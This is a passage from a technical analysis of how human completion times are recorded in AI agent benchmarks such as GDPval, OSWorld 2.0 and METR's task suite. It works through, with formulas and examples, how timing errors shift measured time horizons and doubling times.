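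Patwardhan and colleagues give two average completion times for the 220 published tasks. In their cost analysis, a task takes a professional 404 minutes (6.7 hours) on average, but their summary statistics give a mean of 9.5 hours, a median of 5 and a range from half an hour to 100 hours. The higher mean may include reviewers' estimates, since occupational experts also rated each task's completion time. In the full set, the mean is 8.6 hours and the median is 4. The longest task, at 605 hours, adds almost half an hour to that mean.

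The difference between the two averages affects whether AI saves time. Suppose a professional has a model attempt the task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and H the human time. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%. R was 109 minutes, which OpenAI's software logged while graders worked. With H at 404 minutes, T is 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With H at 9.5 hours, the factor is 1.24. But if H is really below 291 minutes, using GPT-5 wastes time. The professionals would only have to overstate their hours by about 40% for the saving to disappear.

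*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses two expert deliverables for each of the 220 tasks, one made without AI and one with it, and a recorded time for each deliverable. The time without AI explicitly includes setting up, reading the sources, doing the work and checking it. If the experts logged these times as they worked, comparing them with GDPval's reported times task by task would show how accurate the reported times are.

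### Freelancers' hours and prices

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, and video and audio production. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $15 to $200 each. They also found 33 suitable works online and asked the creators how long each had taken and what it was worth.

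The person who did each project reported its hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

Most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old, but even a year later, few people remember whether a logo took 9 hours or 14. Freelancers who charged a fixed price didn't need to track their hours. Those who charged by the hour may have kept records, but these show the hours billed, which can include padding or leave out unpaid corrections.

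The prices can be used to roughly check the reported hours. Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour, but the recruited freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour. They may have sold samples of their better-paid projects, the online creators may charge more, or the freelancers may have underreported their hours. At $10 an hour, the average project would have taken about 63 hours instead of the reported 28.9.

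A job's price is not a good substitute for the hours it takes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and o1's success rate.

The reported hours don't always match the task that the agent gets. In some projects, the freelancer's deliverable has extra features that Mazeika and colleagues left out of the brief. Evaluators have to ignore these features, but the hours include the time spent on them. The freelancers also supplied the briefs after finishing the work, when they knew which details mattered. Because they sold finished samples, the data contain no abandoned projects.

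An agent completes a project if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators decide this by majority vote. They agreed with each other 94% of the time, but the agents they judged in 2025 failed nearly every project, often with obvious faults such as missing or corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the agents' work improves.

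### Annotators' times in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which agents operate a computer through its screen, such as filing an expenses claim using receipts, emails and bank records. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. About 70% of the tasks take more than an hour.

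A small team of in-house annotators devised about 90% of the tasks and built the files, websites and scoring programs for them. They learned unfamiliar software from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments. Before a task entered the benchmark, two annotators independently completed it. Two annotators timed the task to produce the human time. XLANG Lab also calls this figure an "estimated completion time" for a skilled user, so the annotators may have adjusted their own times to allow for greater skill.

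The annotators built the tasks together, so they knew what to expect from them. In ten of the tasks, the situation changes partway through, for example when a new email arrives, and in 39 the agent has to resolve conflicting information. Annotators who had designed similar traps would check for them early, which makes their times too short for a newcomer. Other factors could make the times too long. An engineer who uses the design program FreeCAD every day would be faster than someone who learned it from videos, and the recorded times may include some of the annotators' work checking the instructions and scoring. It isn't clear which error is larger.

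Each task has an average of 27 checks, and it counts as complete only if the final state of the computer passes all of them. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The humans' success rate is a weak indicator of difficulty because XLANG Lab removed tasks that proved infeasible.

The agents' results support the human times for long tasks, since none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task rated above 163 minutes. Human time predicted difficulty poorly for short tasks. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, based on the agents' average partial scores. XLANG Lab concludes that trends in software time horizons carry over only partly to general computer use.

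However, the percentages imply that only nine tasks took people less than 30 minutes, and that agents found one of them easy and four hard. The human times for some of those four may also have been too short. If people's times vary as much as METR estimates, the average for two people is typically off by a factor of 1.7, so a task rated at 25 minutes could easily take 40. XLANG Lab still has the better explanation for the agents' difficulties, which is that a person easily closes a moving pop-up, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

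### OpenAI's research tasks

The tasks in OpenAI's reports are requests that its researchers gave to coding agents during their normal work. The November 2026 report groups them by estimated human time, such as two to four hours or four to eight.

In its September 2026 post on the same kind of data, OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the sessions, to judge whether they succeeded, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. It describes the hours only as "the estimated time a human would take". OpenAI doesn't explain who or what makes the estimates, and reports no check against people who were timed. The classifier may also estimate the hours, much as Claude did for METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun.

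An estimator that can see the agent's session might overestimate a task's length because the agent struggled with it. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a person 3 hours, and agents succeed at half of them. If the estimator rates 20 of the failures at 5 hours because the agents struggled, the success rate becomes 63% (50 of 80) for tasks rated at two to four hours and zero for those rated at four to eight. Success then appears to fall with task length even though all the tasks are equally long. OpenAI could prevent this by showing the estimator only the request.

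It is also unclear whose time the estimates describe. Fitting METR's curve to the October success rates, 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), gives the agents a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. If the estimates are for OpenAI's own researchers and an outside expert would need five times as long, the horizon would be about 11 hours of the outside expert's time.

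OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). From August to October, success rates were 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If communication's share of requests in these two categories rose from a quarter to three quarters, the combined success rate would rise from about 50% to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

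Both news outlets describe the successes as work that agents completed without human help. In the September post, however, a session could count as a success even if a researcher had intervened, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If OpenAI used the same definition in November, humans still did some of the work counted in the hours assigned to those tasks.

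### How METR graded other benchmarks' human times

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine benchmarks and graded the human data for each on a three-level scale. The highest grade meant that people had attempted every task. The middle grade meant that the benchmark had approximate annotations or human data on a random sample of tasks, and the lowest meant that it had only estimated durations.

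METR describes a variety of sources for its time data. Most of its own tasks had baselines. For SWE-bench Verified, it used OpenAI's time labels, which fit the description of the middle grade. For the original OSWorld, it used the length of recorded demonstrations, and for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it took times from published recordings. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems.

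Even the highest grade refers to attempts, whether or not they succeeded. METR also handled failed attempts differently across benchmarks. People succeeded at 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided all the demonstration lengths by 0.72, which made them 38% longer. It did not make this correction for its own tasks.

METR estimated times for Mock AIME, based on a mathematics exam with 15 questions in 180 minutes, without timing anyone. It assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 5 minutes for the shortest question and 24 for the longest. METR then adjusted the times for how often a strong contestant would succeed, which it assumed was 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. If it divided by the success rate, as it did for OSWorld, the first question stays at about 5 minutes but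 the last becomes a 4-hour task, mostly because of the assumed success rate rather than the estimated working time.

METR also looked at video length as a substitute for human time and found that it predicted success poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can skip through a long video to find the relevant scene, so its length doesn't measure how long the question takes to answer.

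### Comparing horizons between benchmarks

GPT-5 has results on METR's tasks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumes a typical steepness for the curve and finds the horizon that would produce that score. In simplified form, with every task at the median length t and a success rate of p, the horizon is

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.86, GPT-5's 39% win rate on GDPval gives a horizon of about 3 hours, and its 1.7% score on the Remote Labor Index gives a horizon of about 6 minutes. On METR's own tasks, its horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes.

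The hours on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come from similar sources, so reporting errors are unlikely to explain much of the thirtyfold difference. To account for all of it, the freelancers would have had to understate their hours by a factor of about 30, and the rate of $10 an hour suggests a factor of about 2 at most. Most of the gap must come from the work itself, since many freelance projects involve video, 3D models or other visual material that agents handled badly in 2025. The 6-minute figure is also an extrapolation far below the length of a typical project, and METR warns that this method can be very inaccurate so far from the median.

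The 3 hours on GDPval and the 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks differ by a factor of only 1.3, less than the factor of 1.4 between GDPval's two averages for the same tasks. These figures therefore can't show whether GPT-5 is better at office work or at software.

The two benchmarks also define success differently. On GDPval, an agent whose work is as good as a professional's wins about half of the comparisons, or slightly fewer if some end in ties, regardless of task length. A 50% horizon on GDPval is therefore the task length at which the agent's work matches the professional's, while on METR's tasks it is the length at which the agent fails half the time, and a professional might do much better. Correcting the human times would not make the two horizons equivalent.

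METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, a gap too large for timing errors alone to explain. OSWorld's times may be too short because someone demonstrating a task usually knows the steps. But if a first attempt took five times as long, the horizons would still be 8 to 20 times shorter than for software. Measuring small differences between benchmarks would require timing the same people on a sample of tasks from each.

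| Benchmark | Source of the human time | Clock running? | What counts as done | Typical human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (220 published tasks) | task author's report, checked by reviewers | no | graders prefer the agent's work to the professional's | median 5 hours, range 0.5 to 100 |
| Remote Labor Index | report by the freelancer or creator | not required | a reasonable client would accept it | median 11.5 hours, some over 100 |
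| OSWorld 2.0 | two in-house annotators | yes, but possibly adjusted | final state passes every check | median 1.6 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks | estimates of unstated origin | no | an AI classifier judges that the session succeeded | ranges such as 2–4 and 4–8 hours |
| Original OSWorld | length of demonstrations | yes | final state passes a check | median about 2 minutes |
| WebArena | published recordings | yes | task-specific check | – |
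| MATH | one METR researcher | yes | correct answer | – |
| Mock AIME | METR's assumptions about the exam | no | correct answer | 5 to 24 minutes before adjustment |

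## How a timing error changes the horizon and the doubling time

Some timing errors change every agent's horizon but not the trend across agents, while others also change the trend. METR's curve gives an agent's chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)). If the task length t is wrong, the same successes and failures produce a different horizon h, a different steepness β, or both. The examples below use a β of 0.86 unless noted otherwise. At that steepness, an agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

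### The same error on every task

Suppose every recorded time r is c times the true time t. Replacing log t with log r − log c gives

p = σ(β(log(c × h) − log r))

If every human time is off by the same factor c, the steepness of an agent's success curve stays the same and a horizon of h becomes c × h. For example, if every time is twice too long, an agent with a true horizon of 1 hour gets a measured horizon of 2 hours, and its 80% horizon rises from 12 minutes to 24. The horizons of all other models double too. On a logarithmic graph of horizon against release date, the line moves up without tilting, so the doubling time doesn't change.

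A timing error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor shifts forecasts by only one doubling time for each factor of 2. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would come 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would come 4.8 years later. A tenfold error in every time would shift the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

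The factor of 1.25 that METR mentions for different timing conventions would move o1's forecast by 70 days if it applied to every task. If it applied only to the long tasks or only to the short ones, it would also change the doubling time.

### Errors that depend on task length

A simple formula for such errors is r = a × t^k, where a and k are constants. If k is 1, every time is wrong by the same factor. If k is above 1, the recorded times are more spread out than the true ones, and if it is below 1, they are closer together. Substituting this into the curve gives

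p = σ((β/k)(log(a × h^k) − log r))

If the true horizon is h, the recorded horizon is a × h^k. Its logarithm grows k times as fast as the logarithm of h, so the recorded doubling time is the true doubling time divided by k.

For example, suppose true horizons rise 16-fold in 28 months, from 15 minutes to 4 hours. That is four doublings, so the true doubling time is 7 months. Now suppose the 4-hour tasks are labelled correctly but the 15-minute tasks are labelled 5 minutes. The recorded horizon then rises 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings, so the recorded doubling time is 28/5.6, or 5 months. Here k is log 48/log 16, or about 1.4, and a one-hour task would be labelled 35 minutes. Someone extending the recorded trend would expect a one-month horizon 27 months after the 4-hour one, instead of 38 months after.

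If the 15-minute tasks are labelled correctly but the 4-hour tasks are labelled 2 hours, the recorded rise is only 8-fold, k is 0.75 and the doubling time looks longer than it is, at 9.3 months. Leaving out failed baselines probably has this effect on METR's trend. The 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified may be an example of the opposite error, which makes the doubling time look too short.

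The wider the range of horizons, the less an error at one end changes the doubling time. In the first example, a threefold error on the shortest tasks cuts the doubling time by 28%. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon doubled nearly twelve times, and a threefold error adds only 1.6 doublings. The error would shorten METR's doubling time from 207 days to about 182.

An error of this form can't be detected from the agents' results, because the curve is still exactly logistic and fits the wrong times as well as it would fit the right ones. The curve does become less steep. With a k of 1.4, for example, the 80% horizon falls from about a fifth of the 50% horizon to about a tenth. But nobody knows an agent's true steepness beforehand, so the flatter curve isn't enough to identify the error, and finding it requires timing more people.

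Even with exact completion times, a tenfold increase in time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As horizons pass through this range, progress can appear to speed up even when ability is growing steadily.

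### Random error in measured times

Baseliners are sometimes unusually slow or fast, so a task's recorded time depends partly on chance, even without any systematic bias. If a collection has few very long tasks, one recorded at 10 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that slow people attempted than a longer task that fast people attempted. METR therefore concludes that the recorded times for most of its longest tasks are probably too long. Leaving out failed baselines biases times toward being too short, and both biases can affect the same task.

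Calculating the effect on horizons takes some assumptions. Suppose the logarithms of the true task lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, centred on a typical length m. The errors in the logarithms are also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. They are independent of the true lengths, and they have no effect of their own on whether an agent succeeds. Under these assumptions, a lemma from Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives the average true length of tasks with recorded time r:

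average of log t = log m + b(log r − log m), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Because b is below 1, a task's true length is on average closer to m than its recorded length is. Suppose a collection has a typical length m of 1 hour, and 95% of its true lengths lie between 6 minutes and 10 hours. METR estimates that s is 0.78 with one successful baseline per task, which makes b 0.69 for this collection. Tasks recorded at 10 hours then have a true length of about 5 hours on average, and tasks recorded at 6 minutes have a true length of about 12 minutes.

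An agent with a true horizon of 5 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks recorded at 10 hours, so its recorded horizon is about 10 hours. In general, the recorded horizon is m × (h/m)^(1/b), which is further from m than the true horizon is, so agents with horizons above m look stronger than they are and those below m look weaker. This formula has the form a × h^k with k = 1/b, so random error also multiplies the doubling time by b, which makes progress look faster.

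The size of the effect depends on how widely the task lengths are spread. The table uses a true doubling time of 7 months and an agent whose true horizon is 5 hours, five times the typical task length.

| Range of 95% of true lengths | Successful baselines per task | b | Recorded horizon | Recorded doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 0.69 | 10.2 hours | 4.9 months |
| 100-fold | 4 | 0.90 | 6.0 hours | 6.3 months |
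| 1,000-fold | 1 | 0.84 | 6.9 hours | 5.9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 4 | 0.95 | 5.4 hours | 6.7 months |
| 100,000-fold | 1 | 0.93 | 5.6 hours | 6.5 months |
| 100,000-fold | 4 | 0.98 | 5.1 hours | 6.9 months |

METR's tasks last from about a second to 30 hours, a range of about 100,000-fold. Tasks with measured times have an average of nearly four successful baselines each. According to the last row, random error would lengthen the horizon by only 3%. This is consistent with METR's finding that adding random error to the human times hardly changed its results.

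The last row is too optimistic for recent models, though, because METR's task lengths don't follow a normal distribution. SWAA tasks take at most about 30 seconds, most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, and few tasks fall in between. If a task's recorded time is 20 hours, its true time is probably closer to the typical HCAST time, not to the middle of the whole collection. HCAST alone spans a range of about 1,800-fold, so the 1,000-fold rows are a better guide for a model with a horizon of several hours. Estimated times are also less accurate than measured ones. METR puts s at 1.05 for estimated times, and if every task in the 1,000-fold collection had one, the 5-hour horizon would appear to be 8.9 hours.

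Random error also flattens the curve of success rate against recorded time. In the 100-fold collection with single baselines, a tenfold increase in recorded time corresponds to only a fivefold increase in true time, so the success rate falls more gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which used workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, tested whether such error could explain why its curve was flatter than METR's. It started from METR's slope and added simulated errors to the task times until the slope matched its own. This required a median error of a factor of 5.5, which the study calls implausibly large. METR's estimate of s for a single baseline corresponds to a median error of a factor of about 1.7.

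### Coarse labels

A label such as "15 minutes to 1 hour" causes a different kind of error, because every task in the range gets the same recorded value while the true times scatter around it. *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error* (2023) calls this kind of error Berkson error. RE-Bench's 8-hour rating is another example.

Suppose an agent completes every task that takes a person less than 2 hours and fails every longer one. Its 50% and 80% horizons are both 2 hours. If the true times scatter around the labels with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, half of the tasks labelled 2 hours really take less time and half take more. The agent succeeds at half of them, so its measured 50% horizon is still 2 hours. But a fifth of the tasks labelled 67 minutes really take more than 2 hours. The agent fails those, so its measured 80% horizon falls to 67 minutes.

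Real agents have gradual curves, and averaging a gradual curve over the scatter makes it flatter still. A formula in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) gives the approximate result. If the logarithms of the true times have a normal scatter with standard deviation s around the label, the steepness becomes

β′ = β/√(1 + 3β²s²/π²)

An agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 has a true 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If the true times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a fourfold range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, s is only 0.4 and the recorded 80% horizon is 23 minutes. With an s of 1.05, it is 20 minutes. The reduction is larger for agents with steeper curves. If β is 2 instead, an s of 1.05 reduces the 80% horizon from 1 hour to 42 minutes.

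Coarse labels leave the 50% horizon unchanged only if each label is in the middle of the true times. If most tasks labelled 30 minutes actually take 50, the label is too short as well as coarse, and the horizon shifts as with any other systematic error. When the labels are well centred, coarseness has almost no effect on the doubling time of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon also doubles at the same rate, as long as the scatter and the steepness of the agents' success curves don't change.

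Tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for AI, so a flat curve isn't proof of bad labels. Nguyen and Fithian average their curve over this variation. For this reason, Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the 80% horizon for a task picked at random. The second is shorter, and better timing would not lengthen it to match the first.

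The effect of errors in expert time estimates depends on how the experts make them. If an estimate is the true time multiplied by a random factor, long horizons are overestimated. If an unsure expert writes down the usual time for tasks of that type, the true times scatter around the estimate, and the 50% horizons need no correction.

Researchers can't tell which kind of error they have by adding more noise to the times and refitting the curve. Zhao points out that the results change with the added noise either way, because the added noise is itself random error. Extrapolating back to zero noise then corrects for an error that may not exist. In Zhao's example with Berkson error, the correction overshoots by 5.5% for errors as large as those in METR's single baselines and by 9.9% for errors as large as those in its estimates. That example concerns a quantity calculated from repeated runs,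 not the horizon itself.

### Errors in the longest tasks

An agent with a 16-minute horizon fails almost every 17-hour task. Its fitted curve predicts a 3% success rate on these tasks, or 1.5% if someone mislabels them as 34-hour tasks. The agent's failures fit both predictions, so the wrong label hardly affects its horizon. For an agent with a 17-hour horizon, the same error lowers the predicted success rate from 50% to 36%. That agent still succeeds on half the tasks, so its fitted horizon has to rise.

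To see what this does to a trend, take a collection with equal numbers of tasks at 11 lengths from 1 minute to 17 hours, each length twice the one before. Suppose the labels for the two longest, 8.5 and 17 hours, are twice too long and all the others are right. The true horizon doubles every 7 months. Refitting both the horizon and the steepness for each agent gives these results:

| Month | True horizon | Recorded horizon | Doubling time since the previous agent |
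|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | – |
| 14 | 64 minutes | 71 minutes | 6.6 months |
| 28 | 4.3 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.1 months |
| 42 | 17 hours | 33 hours | 5.6 months |

Progress appears to accelerate although its true pace is constant. Only two of the 11 task lengths are wrong, but the newest agent's horizon nearly doubles because those two are the closest to its horizon and the collection has no tasks longer than these to limit the curve. If the two longest tasks were instead labeled at half their true length, the last two agents would get horizons of 3.2 and 9.7 hours. The doubling time between them would appear to be nearly 9 months, so progress would seem to slow down.

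METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it enlarged its task collection. Most of the completion times it added for long tasks were estimates. A timing error with a k of 1.22 would shorten the doubling time by the same amount, but so would a difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks, which METR suspects exists.

Success rates on medium-length tasks with well-measured times can be used to check for acceleration without relying on the longest labels. In the example, the four agents succeed at 23%, 50%, 77% and 92% of the 64-minute tasks. The odds of success rise by the same factor of 3.3 from each agent to the next, so the acceleration comes from the labels. The check stops working once agents almost never fail the medium-length tasks, because the odds then depend on a handful of failures.

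## Reanalyses that treat human times as uncertain

METR and several outside analysts have refitted METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changes little in their refits, but the horizons of individual models can change by a third or more.

### What METR's intervals leave out

Kwa and colleagues based the 2025 paper's intervals on 10,000 random redraws of the task families, the tasks and the agents' attempts, but kept the human times fixed. The intervals also depend on the logistic curve having the right shape, and they don't account for failed baselines.

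Errors in the horizons are highly correlated across models because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the one-hour tasks in the collection are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon comes out too short, and the trend line shifts down but keeps the same slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the doubling time, with its margin of about 19% either way, than in any single model's horizon.

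METR also added random error to the human times and found that the results hardly changed, so the error already in the data probably had little effect too. But the best model in the 2025 paper had a horizon of 110 minutes, well below the length of the longest tasks, where timing errors matter most. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and no task in the collection was longer than 30 hours.

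In its note on modelling assumptions that month, METR estimated how much recent models' horizons depend on its choices:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a setting that had made every curve too flat (METR has adopted this) | up to 20% lower | generally higher |
| Using other reasonable curve shapes | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | less affected |
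| Correcting for random error in task lengths | about 30% lower (possibly 0–60%) | about 20% higher (possibly 0–50%) |
| Leaving out the SWAA tasks | changes by less than 10% | changes by less than 10% |

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction, and its published intervals account for this. Most of the changes in the table leave a model's horizon inside its published interval, but nearly all of them lower the horizon.

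### Taking the noise out of task lengths

METR checked the accuracy of its estimates using tasks for which a researcher had written down an estimate before any baseliner succeeded. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, and about 80% of single baselines were within a factor of 3, so an estimate is only somewhat less reliable than one timed attempt.

The simplest correction was to cap every task length at 8 hours. Some models' horizons still exceeded 8 hours, which METR takes as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks are not causing the results. But a cap cannot correct a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours, and any horizon above 8 hours is then an extrapolation, because no task in the capped data is longer than that.

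METR's other correction, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), works backwards from added noise. METR adds random error to the task lengths, refits the curve and repeats this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then fits a formula to the average result:

H(λ) = H(0) × g^λ

H(0) is the horizon METR normally reports, and λ is the added error variance, as a multiple of the error variance METR thinks the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 gives the horizon without any error. For Claude Opus 4.6, g is about 1.57, so doubling the error variance raises the horizon from 12 hours to nearly 19 on average, and removing the error lowers it to 7.6.

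The result depends less on the shape of the curve after the correction than before it. In this table for Claude Opus 4.6, the uncorrected horizons follow from the percentage changes METR reports:

| Curve | Uncorrected horizon | Corrected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Success rate never above 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
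| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

Among METR's alternatives, the curve with a shared steepness was also the best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Noise probably matters less with this curve because noise raises the newest model's horizon mainly by flattening that model's own curve, and a shared steepness prevents that.

METR warns against relying on the exact figures. In individual simulations, doubling the error variance increased the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by between 0% and 150%. Zhao's objection also applies, since SIMEX overcorrects if the true times scatter around the estimates rather than the estimates around the true times. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon, which fits METR's earlier finding that noise hardly affected the 2025 results.

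### Human data for outside analysts

In early 2026, Moss refitted METR's data with a statistical model that estimates the AI models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Moss treated the human times as known because METR's public files seemed to contain only one average per task, and warned that this made all the intervals too narrow and "could be a big deal". Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

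Moss also found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the data equally well. The horizon would reach one month in about September 2028 with steady growth, or about November 2027 on one accelerating curve. Errors in the human times for the longest tasks can look like acceleration, so allowing for them would make it even harder to tell these trends apart.

The treatment of human times has a much larger effect on the 80% horizon. METR's figure was 42 minutes for the newest model in Moss's original analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March note, suggested a reason for the 5-minute figure. Moss's model uses a single parameter for how far a task's difficulty departs from what its human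 time predicts. If a researcher lists a 3-hour task at one hour, the model treats it as an exceptionally hard one-hour task.

Barry had built a similar model that calculates horizons only from tasks with measured times. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Barry was surprised that METR's critics so rarely mention the estimated times, since the problem will grow as tasks get longer.

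More of the human data was public than Moss had thought. Barry pointed out that METR's files mark each task length as a baseline or an estimate. Korenblit, a data science student who replied to Moss, then found the individual human attempts in the same repository and used them to add timing error to the model. Barry had heard that only 60% of METR's estimates for some tasks were within a factor of 3 of the baseline average. Korenblit therefore raised the assumed standard deviation of the error in estimated times from 0.8 to 1.25 on the logarithmic scale, and the results changed little.

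Korenblit also found more extreme times among the individual attempts, especially slow ones, than METR's log-normal model of the differences between people predicts. A distribution with heavier tails fit the data much better. A single extreme time can distort an average of only four. If four baseliners take 50, 60, 70 and 600 minutes, the geometric mean is 106 minutes, while the median is 65.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

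*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from 29 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to carry uncertainty in human times through to the trend's horizons and doubling times. It gives each task a range of plausible times instead of one exact time, to account for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and the rough estimates METR uses when nobody succeeded.

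METR's own error estimates show roughly how wide such ranges are. For a task listed at one hour, the 95% range is about 28 minutes to 2 hours 9 minutes with four successful baselines, and 13 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes with one. If the hour is a researcher's estimate, the range is 8 minutes to nearly 8 hours. Failed attempts also provide evidence. For example, if someone worked for 5 hours without finishing, the shortest of these times are less plausible.

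ErnestScribbler reports four main results:

| Result | Size |
|---|---|
| Change in the doubling time, in every version of the analysis | less than 10% |
| Widening of the horizons' intervals | 14% |
| Change in horizons if all times are off by the between-person spread | a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Increase in horizons from counting failed attempts | 28–47% |

The intervals widen by only 14% because the choice of tasks had already made them wide and because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose METR's interval runs from half the horizon to twice the horizon. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, the new interval extends a factor of 2.2 either way. Independent errors add as squares, so the uncertainty in human times alone would give an interval √(1.14² − 1) = 0.55 times as wide as the original. That is a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is still considerable.

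The factor of 2.3 applies if the baseliners were all slower, or all faster, than the people METR wants to describe. METR's curve implies that an error shared by every task multiplies every horizon by the same factor instead of averaging out. The 2.3 is close to the factor of 2.2 that METR found for the differences between its baseliners. An error of this size would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 2 or 11 hours instead of 4 hours 49 minutes. ErnestScribbler doesn't claim that METR's times are off by this much, and METR's baseliners would have to be quite unusual for that to be true.

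METR had not estimated how much counting failed attempts would lengthen its tasks. An increase of 28–47% would bring the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to between 6 hours 10 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes. The simplest survival model would suggest a larger increase. About half of the HCAST and RE-Bench baselines failed, so that model would roughly double the times if the failures had lasted as long as the successes. But many baseliners probably gave up early, and an early failure is weak evidence of how long the task takes. Even the smaller increase may be too large if it counts people who stopped because they lacked the right expertise.

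For the newest models, counting failures raises the time horizon, while METR's correction for noise lowers it. If the two adjustments could be multiplied, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would fall by 36% and then rise by 28–47%, to about 10 to 11 hours. This is a rough calculation, since a statistical model that included both effects might give a different total. But it shows why correcting for just one of them could leave the horizon further from the truth than correcting for neither.

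The small change in the doubling time is plausible too. If counting failures added nothing to GPT-4o's horizon of 9 minutes and 47% to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, it would add 0.56 of a doubling to the roughly 6.3 doublings between the two models. That would shorten the doubling time by only 8%, even though the correction affects just one end of the trend.

ErnestScribbler used AI to write practically all of the code and developed the ideas for the analysis with it. The code is public, but the post has no comments so far. The factor of 2.3 needs no further confirmation, but the 14% and the 28–47% depend on code that apparently nobody else has checked in public. Another analyst could rerun the code or, better, write a new version without looking at the original.

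### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that might change the doubling time. METR's staff assigned people to tasks by hand and may have given the hardest tasks to the strongest baseliners. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than a typical baseliner's, while the times for easy tasks would be about right.

If METR gives harder tasks to faster baseliners, its data will make progress look slower than it is. For example, a typical baseliner might need 10 minutes for an easy task and 8 hours for a hard one. If METR gives the hard one to people who work twice as fast, it records 10 minutes and 4 hours. If models really progress from a 10-minute horizon to an 8-hour one in 28 months, their horizon doubles 5.6 times, or once every 5 months. METR's data would show only 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.1 months.

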